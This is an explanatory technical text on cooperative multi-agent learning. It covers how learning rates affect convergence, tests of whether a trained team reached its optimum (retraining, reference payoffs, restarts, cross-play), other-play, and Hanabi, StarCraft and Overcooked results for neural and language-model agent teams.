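B's starting policy now counts twice as much in determining the outcome, because B changes slowly and A adapts to it. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, agents with equal learning rates reach a payoff of 10, while agents with these unequal rates reach a payoff of 2. Multiplying A's payoff by four has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by four, since either change makes its gradient steps four times as large.

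In matching pennies, no ratio of learning rates produces convergence. The circles become ellipses, and step sizes h and h′ multiply the size of the ellipse by √(1 + 16hh′) at each step. In other games without a potential, the ratio can decide whether learning converges. Suppose three agents choose numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, and each receives

−xᵢ²/2 − 2.5 xᵢxⱼ

where agent j is the next agent in a circle. The only equilibrium is for all to choose 0. With small steps of equal size, the agents spiral away from it. If one of them learns ten times as fast as the other two, they spiral in.

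Unequal information has milder effects as long as the payoff is common. An agent with less data has noisier gradient estimates, which matters mostly near the boundary between two basins of attraction. An agent that sees less of the state has fewer policies available, which may lower the best payoff the team can reach, but all the agents still follow gradients of the same function.

| Difference between the agents | Does gradient play with small steps settle? | What else changes |
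|---|---|---|
| Learning rates or payoff scales, in a game with a potential | Yes | Which equilibrium the agents reach |
| Amount of data, with a common payoff | Yes, if the step sizes shrink suitably | Which equilibrium they reach, partly by chance |
| View of the state, with a common payoff | Yes, but possibly only at a local optimum | The best payoff the team can achieve |
| Small private payoffs that leave no potential | Not always | The possible gain from changing policy stays small if the private payoffs are small over the whole run |
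| Learning rates, in a game without a potential | Depends on the game and sometimes on the ratio | Whether an equilibrium attracts or repels learners |
| Directly opposed payoffs, as in matching pennies | No, at any ratio of learning rates | Average play can still match the equilibrium |

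## Testing whether a trained team has reached its optimum

A designer can measure a trained team's payoff but usually does not know the optimal payoff, because computing the optimum of a large game is intractable in general. Four tests help, and are best done in this order: retraining one agent, retraining several agents together, comparing the team's payoff with a reference payoff, and repeating the training from new starting policies. If agents from separate training runs must work together, the designer also needs cross-play, which tests such agents as a team.

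### Retrain one agent

The designer freezes every policy except one agent's and lets that agent learn again. The designer then measures the team's new payoff, restores the old policy, and repeats this for each agent. The largest gain estimates the equilibrium gap. This estimate tends to be too low, because retraining may miss the agent's best response. An agent with a nearly deterministic softmax policy has such small gradients that it may hardly change, so it should also retrain from a fresh policy.

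Sampling noise can hide a small gain or create a false one. If the payoff has a standard deviation of 3 points per episode, the difference in mean payoff between 1,000 episodes before retraining and 1,000 after has a standard error of 0.13 points. With ten agents, the largest measured gain will often be positive by chance, so the designer should measure that gain again on new episodes.

Another estimate needs less computation because it uses the value estimates that the agents already have. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages the difference between the estimated value of an agent's best action and that of the action it took, across the situations the team has visited. Training stops when this average falls below 0.1. The measure is reliable only if the value estimates are accurate and the team has visited most of the situations it could reach.

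Neither method measures the optimality gap. At the centre of the penalty game, the equilibrium gap is 0 and the optimality gap is 8. If the payoff at the good corners were 1,000 instead of 10, the optimality gap would be 998 and the equilibrium gap would still be 0. Sokota and colleagues note that retraining the agents in turn and keeping every improvement always ends at an equilibrium, which can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

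### Retrain pairs and larger groups

Let Gₘ be the most that any group of m agents could gain by changing their policies together. G₁ is the equilibrium gap. In a team of n agents, Gₙ is the optimality gap, because the whole team can switch to any joint policy. Gₘ never falls as m grows, since a larger group can always leave some of its members' policies unchanged. Each larger group size therefore gives a lower bound on the optimality gap at least as good as the last, but the number of groups to check grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 252 groups of five.

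The result also depends on how the agents retrain. In the penalty game, two agents that start at the centre and retrain separately from their current policies return to the centre, while a single program that chooses both actions soon finds a corner. When the agents see different things, the program must base each agent's action only on that agent's own observations, or it may find a gain that the separate agents could not achieve.

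Testing only small groups can show no gain even when the team is below its optimum. In the boulder game described earlier, agents earn a bonus only if they all push, and incur a penalty if only some do. If none of four agents pushes, any group of one, two or three would lose by starting to push. G₁, G₂ and G₃ are therefore zero, and G₄ is the whole bonus.

### Compare with a reference payoff

The designer can find the optimum for a small version of the task by checking every joint policy, but the small version must keep whatever makes coordination difficult. In the boulder game, when an agent's partners choose at random, pushing is worthwhile with four agents only if the bonus is far larger, relative to the penalty, than it has to be with two. Success with two agents is therefore only weak evidence that four will succeed, though failure with two is a clear warning.

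Sometimes a game's optimum is clear from its rules. In Trade Comm, one of the games Sokota and colleagues used, two players each receive one of 12 items. Each announces one of 12 words, and then each privately requests one of 144 possible trades. They earn 1 if both request the trade that matches their items, and 0 otherwise. Twelve words are enough to name 12 items, so the optimum is exactly 1. Players who ignore the words and guess each other's items at random earn 1/144 on average. The most they can average without the words is 1/12, for example by agreeing in advance to assume that both hold the same item.

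Independent Q-learning and hysteretic Q-learning did far better than 1/144, and they might have looked successful if the optimum had been unknown. But neither they nor three other standard methods found an optimal policy in any of 32 runs, some lasting 100 million episodes. Sokota and colleagues' method, which searches over prescriptions, found one in 30 of 32 runs after 2,000 episodes. In a simplified bridge game with over 50,000 states, it succeeded in 18 runs, while the other methods succeeded in none.

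For larger tasks, the designer can bracket the optimum. If the team earns U, the best known team policy earns L, and no team policy can earn more than H, then

L − U ≤ optimality gap ≤ H − U

The return of a central learner that sees everything and has found its own best policy can be used as H. When every agent sees the whole state, this value equals the team optimum. When agents see different things, it may be far above the team optimum. In Trade Comm without the words, a central learner could still earn 1, while separate players could earn at most 1/12.

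A better policy from any source, such as another training method, a human expert or a language model, raises L. Hayler and colleagues found that language models reliably solved a small game in which one agent has to make an unusual move that its partner can interpret correctly. Two widely used multi-agent learning methods did not find this solution.

### Repeat the training and keep whole teams

If one training run reaches the optimum with probability 0.24, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs does is

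1 − (1 − 0.24)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Seventeen runs raise it to 0.99. In the random games that Emmons and colleagues generated, restarts improved the results in a similar way.

All agents must then keep their policies from the same run, so the designer should choose a whole team by its joint payoff. Suppose two runs of the penalty game both earn 10, one at (a0, b0) and the other at (a2, b2). If A keeps its policy from the first run and B keeps its policy from the second, they play (a0, b2) and receive k. The designer should also evaluate the chosen team again, because the highest of ten noisy averages usually overestimates that team's true average payoff.

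Agreement between runs does not prove that they found the optimum. In the penalty game with k = −10, ten runs from nearly uniform policies would all reach a payoff of 2, because they start in the centre's basin of attraction.

### Why two optimal teams can fail together

Suppose two agents each choose X or O and receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. One training run produces a team that always chooses X, and another produces a team that always chooses O. Both teams are optimal, but an agent from the first team paired with an agent from the second always receives 0.

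Self-play measures a team's payoff when its agents come from the same run. Cross-play measures the payoff of agents from different runs. For two-agent teams π and π′, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it as

XP(π, π′) = ½ [J(π₁, π₂′) + J(π₁′, π₂)]

where J is the expected payoff and the subscripts show which role each agent plays. If every run is equally likely to settle on X or O, average self-play is 1 and average cross-play is 0.5. With m symbols instead of two, average cross-play is 1/m.

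Eight runs form 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent measurements because each run appears in seven of them. To get valid confidence intervals, Wolski and colleagues pair each run with only one other run of the same implementation.

Cross-play can rank a worse team higher, so it does not measure the optimality gap. In the penalty game with k = −10, teams at the centre earn 2 in both self-play and cross-play. If training instead reaches each of the two good corners with equal probability, teams earn 10 in self-play but average 0 in cross-play. A designer who always deploys the agents from one run together should prefer the corner teams. Cross-play matters if someone may later replace one agent, or if agents from different developers have to cooperate.

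Zero-shot coordination is cooperation between separately developed agents the first time they play together. Their developers may agree on a training method in advance, but not on conventions for the particular game.

### Other-play and evidence from Hanabi

Other-play is a training method for zero-shot coordination, introduced by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it without changing its payoffs. During training, the method applies a random symmetry φ to the partner's policy, so the agents maximise

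the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In the two-symbol game, φ either leaves the symbols alone or swaps X and O. Under other-play, an agent that always chooses X or always chooses O matches its partner only half the time, and no policy can earn more than 0.5. Suppose the game also has a third option, S, which pays 0.9 if both agents choose it. Swapping X and O does not affect S, so other-play leads both agents to choose S and earn 0.9.

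Hu and colleagues tested a larger version with ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 if both agents pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by ordinary self-play earned 1 with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs. Agents trained by other-play earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner. They therefore earned 0.1 less than the optimum with their own partners, which has no benefit if they never play with anyone else.

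Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and separate developers might implement it differently. To test whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues built 22 implementations of other-play for the cooperative card game Yokai and trained eight runs of each. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between runs of the same implementation and 4.85 between runs of different ones. This is encouraging, but it covers only one game, and the researchers had first discarded half of the implementations because their self-play was too weak.

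Hanabi is a harder test. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the players have a limited number of hints to tell each other what they hold. The maximum score is 25. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared three training methods in two-player games:

- Independent PPO applies proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, to each agent separately.
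- High-entropy PPO adds a large bonus for random behaviour during training.
- Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy PPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
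| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |

The first two methods are almost equal in self-play but differ by almost nine points in cross-play. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend checking cross-play as well as self-play when choosing training settings. They obtained compatible policies by training with high entropy and then removing the randomness. They note that in some games this approach cannot find the best policy that respects the symmetries.

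A method whose separate runs play well with each other may still play poorly with other partners. High-entropy PPO did slightly worse than ordinary independent PPO when paired with the bots trained on human games. All three methods scored below 6 with the bot that follows human conventions.

### What benchmarks show about independent learning

An influential early result for independent learning came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights a built-in computer opponent. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared independent PPO with published results for MAPPO, which uses information about the whole state to estimate values during training. After ten million steps, the median win rates on three difficult maps were as follows.

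| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |

These learners were not fully independent, because all the agents shared network parameters. Limiting the size of each policy update was essential, and lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest the limit protects agents from some of the disruption that their partners' learning causes.

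They also inferred that these maps lacked the difficulties of small payoff tables, perhaps because agents that act in sequence can split one hard coordination problem into several easier ones. In the same paper, however, independent PPO did suffer from one of these difficulties, relative overgeneralization, in a hunting game that penalized uncoordinated attacks.

Not all later comparisons favour independent learners. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) introduced a board game in which MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept earning more than they did.

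Recent results for Yokai depend strongly on the size of the game. With nine cards and perfect memory, independent PPO scored 7.5 in self-play, as high as any method that Chirra and colleagues list, but only 1.6 in cross-play. With 16 cards, it scored 0.0 in both. Policies written by a language model scored up to 8.4 in self-play on the same 16-card game, so independent PPO had an optimality gap of at least 8.4 on that game.

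A benchmark win shows only that one method did better than another. Independent PPO reached the highest possible win rate on the StarCraft maps where it won every game. On the map where it won 60%, its optimality gap could be anything from 0 to 40 percentage points, and beating MAPPO does not narrow that range. Outscoring people does not show that a team is optimal either. In nine-card Yokai with imperfect memory, human pairs averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Several policies have since scored higher, but nobody knows how far they are from the optimum.

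### Teams of language-model agents

Language models can use the meaning of words to coordinate, and models from different developers may share conventions learned from similar text. Hayler and colleagues nevertheless found frequent failures in nine small games. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, choosing one action at a time, had high failure rates in seven of them.

In the cat-and-dog game described earlier, Alice can show Bob the animal, which guarantees a payoff of 5, or signal with a light whose meaning they have not agreed on. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 on average. Playing as Alice, GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. In that case, it turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not use the light to tell which animal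 it was.

Hayler and colleagues added a short text to the prompt telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the text also made agents choose a safe option in games where they could have established a convention while playing.

Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models, which wrote their policies as computer programs. Each model had up to two hours to test and revise its program in self-play, and was told to make it work with unknown partners. They ran each model six times, with differently worded prompts and no contact between runs. On six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2, four leading models had average cross-play scores between 120 and 218, compared with −81 to 40 for ordinary self-play training.

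These programs were compatible but not always close to optimal. In Hanabi without written conventions, the best of the four models scored 21.9 in self-play, 2.6 points below independent PPO. Claude Fable 5.1, given a description of human conventions, scored 20.3 with the bot that follows them. Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play with an added incentive to imitate such programs. The networks scored about 24.3 in self-play, 24 in cross-play and 22 with the bot.

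The models may have known some of the games from their training data. Chirra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra failed to name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, but its programs had better cross-play than the earlier methods on all of them. The models also did well on two new layouts. Memorised solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but general conventions from the training data may still have helped. When the instructions set self-play as the only goal, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

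Mixed teams can also fail because some members are weaker. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with one or more o4-mini agents in Hanabi. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. This preliminary result suggests that differences in ability explained more of the mixed teams' loss in score than incompatible conventions did.

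Xie and colleagues examine whether teams of language models persistently select worse equilibria. They prove that if a game has two equilibria and the team keeps selecting the worse one, its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the proof does not establish that teams do this. In their experiments, teams without a selection rule mostly switched between conventions, and debating teams kept randomising. They report teams settling on inferior conventions only as a qualitative observation about failed planning tasks, in which agents met common-sense requirements but violated strict constraints.

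Their remedy is an entropy bonus large enough to leave only one equilibrium. In their example, the game pays 1 for matching on one action, 0.7 for matching on the other and 0 for a mismatch. Once the temperature, which sets the size of the bonus, exceeds about 0.26, only the equilibrium that favours the better action remains. At that temperature, the agents choose the better action 97.5% of the time and earn 0.95 on average.

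A single equilibrium can still have a low payoff. In the penalty game with k = −10, any temperature above 10 also leaves only one equilibrium. At a temperature of 11, the agents choose almost uniformly and earn about 0.24, less than the 2 they would earn at the centre.

In the main experiment, two Qwen3-4B models played a text version of Hanabi, and results were averaged over five runs. The models stayed fixed, and only a small added network learned to choose high-level actions and text-generation settings.

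| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus that varies by agent and situation | 18.7 |
| Same entropy bonus everywhere | 17.1 |
| Three rounds of debate | 15.8 |
| No entropy bonus | 14.3 |

These scores show that the bonus helped, but they don't show how close the best team came to the optimum. Xie and colleagues checked their condition for a unique equilibrium only in this game, because checking it in the larger tasks would have taken too much computation.

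The evidence from other tasks is mixed. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the version with fixed models beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points, but it could choose the best of eight attempts. With one attempt each, it beat the same three-agent team without learned coordination by 1.3 points. In Overcooked, a fine-tuned team of three 8-billion-parameter models scored 114.4 in self-play and 114.9 in cross-play. GPT-4-Turbo's two scores were much further apart, but both were higher, at 182.7 and 144.0.
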